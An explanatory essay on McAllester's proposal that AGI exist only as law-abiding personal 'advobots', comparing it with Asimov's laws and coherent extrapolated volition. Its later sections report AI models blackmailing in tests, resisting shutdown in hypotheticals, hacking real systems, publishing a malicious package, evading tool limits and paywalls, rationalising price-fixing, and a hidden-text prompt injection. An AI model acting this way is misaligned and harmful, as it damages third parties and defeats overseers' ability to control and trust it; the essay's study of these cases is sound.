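# David McAllester's "advobots": one law-abiding AI advocate for each person

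## What McAllester proposed and how it was received

An advobot is a proposed AI that serves one person as a personal advocate and obeys the law. David McAllester, a computer scientist and professor emeritus at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), proposes that the law permit artificial general intelligence (AGI) only in this form. AGI here means an AI system with the general abilities of a normal person or better. Each person would have one AGI, and every AGI would serve a particular person. Nobody could lawfully build an AGI to enrich a company or to look after humanity at large. McAllester developed the idea between 2014 and 2024, calling it at different times the servant mission, the advobot restriction and the servant protocol.

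### McAllester and the singularity

McAllester is known mainly for other work. He joined TTIC in 2002 as one of its first faculty members, became its first Chief Academic Officer and retired in September 2025, according to TTIC's *Faculty Highlight*. He considers his most significant paper to be the one on PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds, theorems about how much worse a trained system is likely to do on new data than on the data it learned from. He also did influential research on AI planning and computer vision, and his work on game search influenced the design of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. He is now working on a start-up, Platonics, which plans to build a competitor to LEAN, a program that checks mathematical proofs. His own timeline of his research has eighteen entries, starting in 1978, none of them on AI safety.

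McAllester was talking about the dangers of AI as early as 2009. That July, Lance Fortnow described a chat with him on the theory blog Computational Complexity (2009) about the "singularity", when computers come to outthink humans. McAllester expected two milestones: "operational sentience", when people can easily converse with computers, and an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer turns itself into a better computer, which then does the same. He would not give Fortnow a date, though he thought the singularity could come in the next couple of decades and was sure it would come eventually. By November he was willing to give odds, which the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review reported as 10 percent within 25 years, or by 2034, and 90 percent within 75 years. He called the prospect an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

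Fortnow's post followed press coverage of a panel on the long-term future of AI, which the president of the AAAI (the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) had commissioned. McAllester chaired its focus group on pace, concerns, control and guidelines. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's own group suggested a campaign to tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were. When a correspondent asked him about that passage, McAllester answered that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally would not dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades and was trying his very hardest to make it happen.

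### Alignment and fundamental goals

Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. In *AI Safety*, slides for a deep-learning course he taught in autumn 2024, McAllester (2024) used the example of hiring a lawyer to explain the narrow version of the problem. The lawyer is on the client's side but bills by the hour, and so has a reason to drag the dispute out. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the client as the principal and the lawyer as the agent. When the agent is an AI, its designers have some say over which interests it has.

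McAllester wants to specify the AI's fundamental goal, the goal it pursues for its own sake. Most goals are instrumental, meaning that someone holds them because they help with something else. A woman saves money because she wants a house, and if she learns that the house has dry rot, she may stop saving. Facts can overturn an instrumental goal like hers, but not a fundamental one. McAllester (2023), in *I. The MathZero Project II. AI Safety, AI Architectures, and AI Consciousness*, described fundamental goals as axioms, independent of anything the system knows about the world. In the standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible brings about the end of humanity. Such a machine could know that people object and still have no reason to stop. Since no amount of knowledge will produce the right goal, somebody has to choose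 it. McAllester proposes a goal and a law that makes it compulsory.

### The servant mission of 2014

McAllester started a blog, Machine Thoughts, in the summer of 2013. Langford (2013) announced it to machine learning researchers in a one-sentence post, *Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*. On 10 August 2014, McAllester published "Friendly AI and the Servant Mission" on his blog. "Friendly AI" was a common name at the time for AI that is safe for people. McAllester uses "mission" to mean the fundamental goal that an AI's designers give it, and the servant mission is to serve a particular person.

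McAllester started from how little anyone knows about when human-level AI will arrive. He recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, used to say it was between five and five hundred years away. McAllester thought this was a sensible answer, and concluded that with so much uncertainty it was prudent to think about friendly AI already. Scott Alexander later quoted the passage in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex.

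McAllester thought it likely that within a decade AI agents would hold compelling conversations about everyday matters, like those at a non-technical dinner, and that this would happen long before machines could program themselves into an intelligence explosion. For a time, therefore, AGI would be "not too intelligent". "The early stages of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be safe", he wrote, and they would make an excellent test bed for the servant mission or rival approaches. People could watch how a machine with the mission behaved and think harder about the approach before the dangerous period began.

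The forecast about conversation held up well. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, almost two years before the forecast's deadline. The claim about safety is harder to judge because it depends on what "safe" covers. A machine with the abilities of an ordinary person could help with ordinary fraud, so McAllester presumably meant that early AGI could not escape human control. Results from the test bed are useful only if a servant that behaves well while it is weak still behaves well once it is strong, and the passages in circulation contain no argument for that.

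### The wording of 2023

By the time he gave a talk on 10 November 2023, McAllester was calling the servant an advobot. He defined a personal advobot as an AI advocate for a particular person X, with this fundamental goal: "within the law, pursue fulfilling the expressed requests of X". The advobot restriction is the rule that AGI may exist only as personal advobots. He wanted the goal to be immutable and part of the machine's core, even as X's requests changed from hour to hour.

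"Within the law" makes legality part of the advobot's goal. An AI that wanted only to please its owner, with a separate filter to block illegal actions, would have a motive to get round the filter. An advobot would have no such motive if its designers succeeded, because an illegal way of meeting a request would not meet its goal. The phrase also refers to the law as it stands at the time, so a legislature could change the conduct of every advobot by passing a statute. McAllester did not specify whose law applies when X lives in one country and the advobot acts in another.

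"Expressed requests" are things that X has actually asked for. They exclude what X secretly hopes for, what X would ask for with better information, and what other people think X needs. The machine therefore has to guess much less about what is in X's mind, though it still has to interpret any request made in ordinary language.

X is one named person, generally called the advobot's "principal" (McAllester also uses "master"). The slides contain no provision for joint principals, so a married couple would have two advobots. A company or ministry would have none of its own and would have to work through those of its staff.

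An advocate in the everyday sense does what the client asks and also looks after the client's interests, but this goal mentions only requests. Suppose a man tells his advobot to put all his savings into a friend's failing restaurant. The request is legal, so an advobot with exactly this goal would do it, whereas a good human lawyer would at least try to talk him out of it first. Or suppose he has forgotten that the deadline for reclaiming his rent deposit is tomorrow. He has made no request, so the advobot would have no reason to act. He could close much of the gap with a standing instruction, such as "warn me before I do something stupid" or even "look after my interests". But then the advobot would have to work out what his interests are, which is the kind of judgement the phrase "expressed requests" seemed to avoid. McAllester does not discuss the difference between requests and interests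 in either set of slides.

### AGI as a legal term

A law that restricts AGI needs some way of telling which systems are AGI. In 2023 McAllester offered what he called a possible legal definition. An AGI is a "non-biological computational system" that has all of these abilities, at least at the level of a normal person:

- It can converse about topics that most people know.
- It understands what would have happened otherwise and what its actions will lead to, and it keeps track of the world as things change.
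- It understands what other people are thinking, as part of that changing world.
- It can pursue goals through action. Examples are informing people, asking them for things, moving money and filing legal documents.
- It has unspoken thoughts, which it remembers and can use for planning or for understanding better.
- It remembers what it hears, reads, says and thinks.

These are abilities of an all-round agent, and most of them have little to do with how powerful a system is. A system that could design a pathogen better than any expert, but forgot everything at the end of each session, would fail the last item and so escape the restriction. A developer could avoid the law by leaving out one ability.

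McAllester did not rely heavily on the list, however. He conceded that AGI is hard to define, but pointed out that "intent", "bodily harm" and "assault" are too, and courts interpret those terms all the time. Perhaps, he suggested, the law can just use the term and let its meaning develop through legal process. Judges could then treat the forgetful pathogen designer as an AGI if that seemed the sensible reading. The comparison is fair up to a point, but courts usually decide what counts as assault after the alleged act. A developer would need to know whether a system was legal before building it, and if the system was dangerous, a later ruling might come too late.

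McAllester also suggested that one might want the law to protect the truth of an advobot's beliefs, since an owner or an engineer might be able to edit them. This would require courts to decide what is true, but he again argued that they have always had to do so.

In the 2023 talk, McAllester also proposed that any system meeting the legal definition of AGI would count in law as conscious, with memory as a particularly important criterion. He did not spell out what would follow from this. The proposal fits awkwardly with the rest of the talk, because most legal discussions treat a conscious being as at least a candidate for some protection of its own, while an advobot fulfils only the requests of the person it serves.

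### What changed in 2024

McAllester presented the idea again in his course at TTIC in autumn 2024. He now called the advobot a "personal AI servant" and the restriction the "servant protocol". The wording of the goal was the same apart from a grammatical slip. The new name, which goes back to the vocabulary of 2014, fits that wording better than "advocate" did, since people expect a servant to carry out requests but not necessarily to have views about their welfare.

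McAllester had dropped the list of six abilities and the clause about legal consciousness, keeping only the appeal to the courts. He replaced the consciousness clause with nearly the opposite rule, that no AI servant should be legally recognized as a person, own property or enter into contracts. In 2023 he had counted financial transactions among the abilities that make a system an AGI. The two positions are compatible if the servant always acts in its principal's name, as an employee does when signing for a firm. It could negotiate a lease, but the tenant would be X. The rule prevents an AI from owning wealth, but it has less effect on what the AI controls in practice, because a servant that manages all of X's accounts can move the money without owning it.

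In McAllester's 2023 slides, moral responsibility passed from the advobot to its master. In 2024 he added that the human principal should be legally responsible for what the AI servant does. He also gave the principal a new right to access the servant's thoughts, and said the servant's goals should be such that it doesn't object to this.

He had also sharpened his definition of the systems he was worried about, which he calls "agentive". In 2023 he called an AGI agentive if it pursued a goal and could take all the kinds of action that people can. In 2024 he instead defined an agentive AI as one that pursues a goal consistently through many rounds of interaction, as a person does when negotiating a contract. He called a chatbot's goal "ephemeral" because it ended as soon as the reply was complete. In both years McAllester judged that the language models of the day were not agentive. AI agents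 that work through long tasks on their own have since become common, so his judgement applies only to the models of that time. His prediction that agentive AI was inevitable has held up better. He told the students that it would come because people would benefit from it. Companies would make more money under AI management, and armies would fight better under AI generals. This explains why he wants to regulate the goals of such systems rather than ban the systems themselves.

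### Reception

The servant mission reached its largest audience in 2015, through the article by Alexander in which McAllester's remark about McCarthy appears. Journalists had been writing that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking might fear AI but that the people who built it did not. Alexander answered on Slate Star Codex with a list of eminent researchers who had made strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk. McAllester was second on the list, after Stuart Russell, and his entry includes the sentence about the test bed, which mentions the "servant mission." Alexander did not explain what the servant mission was or say whether he thought it would work, because he was citing McAllester only as evidence that serious people were concerned.

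Others used him in the same way. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summarised Alexander's article for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. It kept Alexander's conclusion about how far sceptics and believers agree but left out the individual entries. In November 2015 The New Yorker quoted McAllester as uncomfortable with claiming to be 99 percent certain of fifty safe years, which struck him as "hubris". His online encyclopedia biography repeats the test-bed passage as an example of his views on friendly AI, again without assessing the mission.

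Web searches for "advobot" turn up no published critique of the proposal by name, and nobody besides McAllester who uses the word in his sense. This may be partly because he set out the later versions in two sets of lecture slides, with only a few lines to a page. He did ask for criticism. Both sets divide safety work between a "white-hat" team that designs a system and an opposing team that looks for its weaknesses, and McAllester insisted that the field needs both. He classed his own proposal as white-hat work and, with no opposing team to examine it, began listing its weaknesses himself.

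## Why McAllester thinks advobots would be safe

McAllester's argument starts from the claim that self-interest makes agentive AI inevitable. He expects companies, armies and political candidates to adopt it for the advantage it gives them. Candidates, for example, will do better with AI campaign managers. This can happen even if nobody wants a world full of agentive AI, as long as each company or army wants to avoid losing. In 2024 McAllester concluded that people were "bound to use" such systems for their own ends. That leaves open which goal the systems will have.

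Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI through rewards), makes almost the same forecast. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he put the chance that human-level AI eventually arrives at about 90 percent. He doubted that anyone could successfully forbid or control it, because too much value is at stake and there are too many independent actors. This is a problem for McAllester, because incentives strong enough to make people break a ban might also make them break the advobot restriction. His best answer is probably that the restriction takes much less away from people than a ban would. A chief executive could still ask her advobot to run the company, and a general could ask his to plan an offensive. They would keep most of the benefit, so they would have less reason to cheat, though some would still have a reason.

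### An advocate with nothing to gain

Suppose Maria has moved out of a rented flat and her landlord, Tom, has kept her $1,500 deposit because of scratches on the wooden floor. The law where they live lets a landlord deduct the cost of damage but not of ordinary wear. Maria thinks the scratches are ordinary wear.

If Maria hires a lawyer by the hour, she has the principal-agent problem from McAllester's example, and at $300 an hour, five hours of work would use up the whole deposit. A flat fee rewards the lawyer for doing as little as possible. A share of the winnings makes a quick $900 settlement more attractive to the lawyer than months of work to recover the other $600. Maria can choose the least harmful contract, but no contract will change what the lawyer wants.

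The designers of an AI can choose its goals, at least in principle. If Maria's advobot has no fundamental goal except to fulfil her lawful requests, it has no interests of its own and so doesn't create a principal-agent problem. It has no fee to protect and gains nothing from a longer dispute, so when she asks whether to accept $900, it can give her its best estimate.

This addresses the advobot's interests but not its manufacturer's. A company that charged Maria for every hour of computing would profit from prolonging the dispute, as a lawyer who bills by the hour would, and that company would also train the advobot. An advobot that padded its hours for the company's sake would violate the restriction, but someone would have to detect the violation to stop it.

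### Changing the law changes every advobot

Tom has an advobot too, and asks it to help him keep the money. The two advobots exchange photographs, look up repair prices and suggest a compromise. Maria and Tom decide whether to accept it. If they can't agree, either can go to court, where a judge decides.

Tom's advobot can argue that the scratches are unusually deep and wait until the last lawful day to reply. If Tom asks it to forge a repair bill, it can't, because the request falls outside its goal, though Tom could still forge one himself.

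McAllester's first safety feature is that society can limit all advobots at once by changing the law. If a legislature tried to stop landlords from abusing deposits by requiring dated move-in photographs for any deduction, some human landlords would take years to hear about the rule and others would ignore it, but every landlord's advobot would follow it from the day it took effect. Legal scholars O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) similarly want AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government to be loyal to their principals only within legal bounds.

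Few regulators have seen laws obeyed as promptly as advobots would obey them. But advobots would obey bad laws just as promptly, and human reluctance to enforce bad laws has sometimes been useful.

### Who answers for an advobot, and who opposes it

Second, the principal is responsible for what the advobot does, morally in McAllester's 2023 version and legally as well from 2024. If the advobot has no purposes except Tom's, then Tom is the one who decided to fight over the deposit, and he is to blame if fighting was mean. Legal responsibility gives Maria somebody to sue and Tom a reason to be careful about what he asks for.

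The legal half works less well than the moral half. An advobot that functions as designed never breaks the law, so Tom's liability for illegal acts would matter mostly when his advobot malfunctions. Suppose he asks only for a firm letter and the advobot, through a flaw in its training, attaches a false invoice. Tom would be liable for a defect he didn't cause and probably couldn't have found. He would have the right to read the advobot's thoughts, but few landlords would read them all before each letter went out.

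Present law does not assign liability the way McAllester does. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, considers developers who may argue that nobody could have foreseen the personal injuries caused by autonomous AI agents. It rejects this defence where the argument is that the harm came about in a novel or obscure way. If principals carried all the liability, developers would have the least financial reason to fix a dangerous advobot, even though they are best placed to do so. McAllester could avoid this by making both liable, which his wording doesn't exclude.

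The third feature is the number of advobots. Each person has one, so each advobot has a different mission, and advobots oppose one another to the extent that their principals do. McAllester claims that this limits the power of any individual. Tom may own five hundred flats, but when he starts a dispute with Maria, he faces an advobot whose only goal is to do what she has asked.

### Asimov's laws

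McAllester also considers his goal clearer than the alternatives, and in both years he named two of them. The older is the set of three laws built into every robot's brain in Asimov's (1942) science fiction story *Runaround*. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other laws.

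In the story, these laws go wrong. Two men on Mercury will die unless they get selenium, so they send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. They gave the order casually, so the law of obedience has only a weak effect. Speedy is expensive, so the manufacturer has strengthened the law of self-preservation. Because there is danger near the pool, Speedy circles it instead of fetching the selenium. Many of Asimov's later plots depend on the meaning of words such as "human", according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. In 1985 Asimov added a law that takes priority over the other three and forbids robots from harming humanity or allowing it to come to harm.

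An Asimov robot would have trouble with Maria and Tom's dispute. It must not let a human come to harm through inaction, and losing $1,500 might count as harm to either of them. It must also obey humans in general, so Maria could order Tom's robot to hand over the money. An advobot avoids both problems because it has one principal and no duty to prevent harm.

McAllester's goal is clearer in this respect because courts exist to settle what the law means. "Within the law" brings in every statute and precedent in force, and many of those are vague. But if nobody knows whether a scratch is damage or wear, a judge can decide, whereas Asimov's engineers had to work out what "harm" meant to a robot after it had started misbehaving.

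### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on AI risk, proposed the other, more ambitious alternative, which is a goal for an extremely powerful AI acting on behalf of humanity as a whole. The AI would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. It would then act on the extrapolated wishes that cohere across humanity. According to LessWrong's short encyclopedia entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the aim is for an AI to do what we want and not what we tell it, which is nearly the reverse of McAllester's "expressed requests".

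In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred box A isn't really helping him. An advobot might do better than this suggests, since Fred could ask for "the diamond" and let it choose the box. In Yudkowsky's harder case, a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop arguing and follow orders, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. An advobot would act exactly as the genie did if the wish were legal.

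Yudkowsky accepted that a human friend should stop when Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at guessing what others would want on reflection and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He thought a genie needed different precautions. McAllester in effect applies the rule for human friends to machines. I think that's their real disagreement, and who is right depends a good deal on how powerful the machine is. McAllester's rule seems obviously better for a deposit dispute, but it looks much worse if Fred can ask for something that kills him.

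A court can check what Tom asked his advobot to do, which makes his requests a much clearer goal than what he would want if he were wiser and kinder, since nobody can check that. McAllester also doesn't have to settle what is good for everyone. Maria and Tom can have incompatible ideas of fairness, and their advobots don't have to reconcile them.

McAllester gives up any moral judgement beyond the law. Suppose Tom knows that Maria needs the money to secure her next flat. If the law allows him two months to return it and he asks for the longest possible delay, his advobot will get him two months. A human letting agent might at least urge him to return it sooner. Yudkowsky gives the example of racial segregation on buses, which was within living memory when he wrote. He wanted an AI that could anticipate this kind of moral progress, in case some practice that is normal today turns out to be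 as bad. An advobot working under segregation laws would have obeyed them, and would have helped a bus company enforce them if its principal asked. Progress would have to come from people changing the law, as it did then.

Yudkowsky also considered giving each individual their own wish, which is closer to McAllester's scheme. He objected that the programmers would have to fix the rules for how the wishes interact, and that any mistake in those rules would be permanent. McAllester has a good answer, because in his scheme those rules are the law, which legislatures can amend. McAllester has less of an answer to Yudkowsky's question about infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. A baby can express few requests, so somebody else would have to speak for it, but the advobot's goal covers only the person it serves.

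### Free will and existing institutions

McAllester claims that the restriction preserves human free will, and in 2024 he added that it can preserve the structure of society. People, countries and politicians would go on negotiating as usual, with AI help. He gives no argument for the claim about free will, but comparing advobots with a benevolent AI guardian suggests one. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a kind superintelligence would dominate people and leave them unfree, like well-kept pets. If such a machine gave Maria her deposit back, for example, she would have it because the machine approved.

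With an advobot, Maria can pursue Tom out of spite or let him keep the money out of pity, without needing the advobot's approval. Humans also still run the courts and the legislature. Maria could still end up with little freedom in practice if she habitually accepted whatever her advobot suggested. But unlike most advisers, it would have no goal of its own to steer her towards.

### Would an advobot be a slave?

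An obvious moral objection is that McAllester is proposing a race of slaves, and his vocabulary of masters and servants reinforces it. Together, his 2023 clause on consciousness and his 2024 rule against personhood would produce a conscious being with no legal standing. McAllester never proposed the two together, but dropping the consciousness clause doesn't settle whether an advobot would be conscious. If Maria's advobot is conscious, it is unclear whether she may delete it once she has her money.

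Sutton thinks enslaving AIs would be dangerous as well as wrong. He warned at a Future of Life Institute conference that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries", which Slate Star Codex quoted in the same article that listed McAllester. He would rather share power, with social and legal mechanisms to help humans and AIs compete and cooperate. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he suggested in a 2023 talk that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, but excluded systems such as self-driving cars.

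Peter Salib reaches a related conclusion from law in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He argues that treating capable AIs as property probably increases the risk of catastrophe, and that giving them a small set of private-law rights might reduce it. Contract and property are the core of private law, and McAllester's 2024 rule denies AIs rights to both.

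McAllester could reply using Sutton's own definition of a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not for coercion. An advobot whose only fundamental goal is to serve Maria would not rather be doing something else, so nobody has to coerce it. It also has no rival goal to defend against her, so rights of its own would be of little use to it except to help it serve her better.

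I find this convincing as an answer to the warning about adversaries, provided the designers produce an AI with only that goal. If training leaves it with some further goal, Sutton's definition applies, and the law would give the advobot no legitimate way to pursue that goal. The reply is weaker against the moral complaint. In Asimov's story the early robots answer "Yes, Master" because their makers, afraid of a ban, built "slave complexes" into them. Those robots don't seem to mind, but many people would still object to breeding a human who loved servitude, however happy that person was. If advobots are conscious, McAllester would need to explain why building one is different.

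## Whether an advobot would obey its person and the law

McAllester's case assumes that engineers can build an AI that has the goal he wrote down. He knew this was in doubt. In 2024 he showed his students conflicting passages by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the psychologist Steven Pinker about whether a machine would misread its instructions.

### Understanding a request and caring about it

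Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* that a machine never knows about everything people care about. A machine that pursues its goal to an awful result looks stupid to us because we notice when other people are displeased and usually want to avoid displeasing them. We also know that we don't fully know what others want. A machine with a fixed goal may not care what people want or recognize that it doesn't fully know.

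In the essay collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume an AI that is superintelligent and yet causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argues that working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't build a superintelligent machine and forget to include it.

Pinker has turned out to be largely right about understanding. If Maria tells a chatbot of 2026 to get her deposit back from Tom "whatever it takes", it won't think she wants him hurt. But Russell's passage is also about caring, which Pinker's reply doesn't address. As Gwern (2026) writes in *Guardian Angels*, "Just because the AI understands, doesn't mean it cares." A con man, for example, can understand his victims very well without caring about them. McAllester's own principle that facts don't determine goals supports the same conclusion,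 because what Maria meant is a fact about the world, and a machine could know it without having any reason to act on it.

An advobot needs to know what its person means and to have the goal of doing it. Suppose Maria's advobot finds that it can lawfully put pressure on Tom by writing to his elderly mother, and knows that Maria would be mortified. If its goal is to bring about what her words literally describe, it could still write, and use this knowledge only to decide what to hide from her. If its goal is to do what she meant, it won't write. The phrase "expressed requests" fits either goal. McAllester called the interpretation of goals in ordinary language "a deep problem", but he saw no alternative to stating them that way, since people write their laws and treaties in ordinary language too. The best existing method he could show his students was Constitutional AI, a technique from Anthropic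 in which a language model judges actions against a written set of principles. He thought it worked to some extent.

### An assistant that learns its user's values

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, has founded a start-up to build a different kind of personal AI, called a "guardian angel". It would learn to emulate one user's personality, values and preferences, and would ask the user when it was unsure. A guardian angel would have reminded the man who forgot the deadline for reclaiming his rent deposit, because it would have predicted that he'd want a reminder. Gwern says that this "weakly solves the principal-agent problem" by making the agent as much like the principal as possible. It doesn't solve alignment in general, but Gwern expects that an assistant that asked its user frequent questions could act with more than 99 percent autonomy. Its values could even drift a little, as long as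 the drift was too slow to matter within one human lifetime.

Gwern's assistant addresses Russell's worry better than the advobot does, because it picks up concerns its user never thought to mention. It gives other people less protection, since Gwern's definition doesn't mention the law and a faithful copy of a dishonest landlord would be dishonest.

Gwern also raises a problem that McAllester's slides omit. To fulfil Maria's requests, an advobot has to know which requests are hers. A chatbot receives its user's instructions and everybody else's documents as one stream of text, and it can follow an instruction hidden in a document as readily as one from its user. Tom could add a line in white type to his repair estimate telling any AI that reads it to accept $200. Gwern thinks building an assistant around a single user would help, because obeying such a line would be absurd for that person.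 However, Gwern sees little progress towards a general solution between 2021 and 2026.

### Money, power and the off switch

The weaknesses McAllester listed in 2024 were all instrumental goals. An advobot can't fulfil requests once somebody shuts it down, so it has a reason to stay in operation. (Russell's example is a robot that can't bring the coffee if it is dead.) Money, power and friends help with almost any goal. An advobot could therefore start to pursue all of these even if nobody designed it to.

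McAllester replied that an advobot's instrumental goals are also its principal's, and that this alignment "seems appropriate". He is mostly right about money, because whatever the advobot earns in Maria's name is hers. She would give up a good deal of it for a quiet life, but she can tell the advobot so.

The reply doesn't work for self-preservation. Maria wants her advobot to keep working, just as she wants her car to keep working, but she also wants to be able to scrap it. Suppose she asks it on Monday to pursue Tom to the final appeal, but by Friday she is tired of the case and tells it to switch itself off. An advobot that always put the latest request first would comply, but McAllester's wording contains no such rule. An advobot that still gave weight to Monday's request would have a reason to delay shutting down.

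Even with the rule, the advobot would have a reason on Thursday to keep Maria from getting sick of the case, perhaps by holding back discouraging news. McAllester could add that an advobot must never try to influence what its principal asks for next, but it would then be of little use as an adviser, because advice is meant to influence decisions. Maria needs the off switch for when she no longer wants the advobot running, which is when the two of them would disagree about keeping it on.

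Models have already shown behaviour of this kind in tests. In 2026 Anthropic published case studies on its Alignment Science Blog of models that acted on their own motivation against a user's instructions, such as by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. In the company's earlier tests, models had resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing this. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

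### The Waluigi effect

That explanation resembles a weakness McAllester had listed in 2023. Language models learn by imitating people, and people don't always do what they are told. He was worried that a model could flip to the opposite of its assigned role, which is called the "Waluigi effect" after Luigi's evil twin in the Mario video games.

As he explained it, a model that makes cooperative statements could be playing either a sincere helper or somebody pretending to be one. Good behaviour never rules out the pretender, who would behave well too, but one revealed deception rules out the sincere helper. The flip therefore goes only one way, and it could happen on any turn of the conversation. If, for illustration, the chance were a constant one in 1,000 per turn, the chance of a flip within 1,000 turns would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. An advobot might serve its principal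 for decades, so even a much smaller chance per turn would matter.

Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail supports the idea that models learn villainous roles from their training text. It isn't evidence that the flip is permanent, and Anthropic's progress since then suggests that training can make such roles much rarer. McAllester left the effect out of his 2024 slides.

### What "within the law" would require

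*Law-Following AI* (2025), a long law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, develops an idea that McAllester's goal states in three words. The article calls an AI agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions. A loyal agent can be either a law-following AI, which refuses to act illegally even if its principal orders it to, or an "AI henchman", which treats the law as a source of risk to its principal and breaks the law when it expects to get away with it.

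McAllester wants law-followers, but his proposal to make principals liable wouldn't be enough to produce them. Tom's henchman would refuse to forge a repair bill that Maria could trace, but might forge one that she couldn't. O'Keefe and colleagues expect there may be a market for henchmen. They would place legal duties on the AI itself without giving it rights or personhood. That approach is compatible with McAllester's 2024 rule. They would also require anyone deploying an agent for government work, and perhaps for other high-stakes uses, to show first that it follows the law.

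O'Keefe and colleagues are less demanding than McAllester about which laws an AI should have to obey. McAllester makes no distinctions among laws, so an advobot would treat a parking regulation like the law against murder. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and about basic tort law, the rules on compensating people for harm. They think obeying every law might be too burdensome, and they leave the exact list open.

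When the law doesn't address a request, an advobot does what its principal asks. This could include many unpleasant things that are legal mainly because no human has had the patience to do them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to need new laws of their own.

Where the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict what a court would decide than to trust its own reading, because it might reach wildly unorthodox conclusions and act on them. The prediction must leave out any chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or talking the president into a pardon. Some rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, so the agent would have little to predict. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that one judge's mistaken ruling could change the conduct of every law-following AI at once, and suggest giving such cases to panels of randomly chosen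 judges.

The agent also needs guidance on how much legal risk it may take. If Tom's advobot estimates a 60 percent chance that a court would call the scratches damage, may it keep the money? O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some risk. McAllester doesn't discuss the issue, but an advobot that acted only when certain it was within the law would be nearly useless in a dispute, because people mostly go to court over uncertain questions.

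Unjust laws are a harder case for a law-abiding advobot. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. American bus segregation fell partly because passengers refused to give up their seats. An advobot could have drafted their lawsuit, but it probably couldn't have helped them plan the refusal.

### What models did in 2026

In 2024, McAllester told his students that language models were safe, because he didn't consider them agentive. He described each as a "servant" with no goals of its own. By 2026, models were pursuing a single goal for a day or more, and some did real damage.

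Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases. The company had started looking for such incidents after its rival OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. In each case, Anthropic had asked a Claude model, as a security exercise, to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error, and it set no limits on where the model could look. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

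In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and needed an email address to register. It first tried to get money for a phone number, using payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a real security company's database.

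Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, realised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one, and attacked without checking. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped attacking once it discovered the mistake. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the exercise, it usually carried on attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

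Anthropic blamed "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish the task, and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the model continue. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that its environment was real barely changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what the models had done.

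The absence of hidden goals is good news for McAllester, but the instrumental goals he listed appeared anyway. Mythos 5 sought money and accounts to help it solve a puzzle, although nobody at Anthropic shared those aims. Biased reasoning may be worse for an advobot than disobedience, because an AI that sincerely tried to obey the law could still break it by finding reasons why it didn't apply. Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

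These were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards removed, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. Errors also occurred outside the one faulty setup. In a British government test where the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

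The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are milder. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

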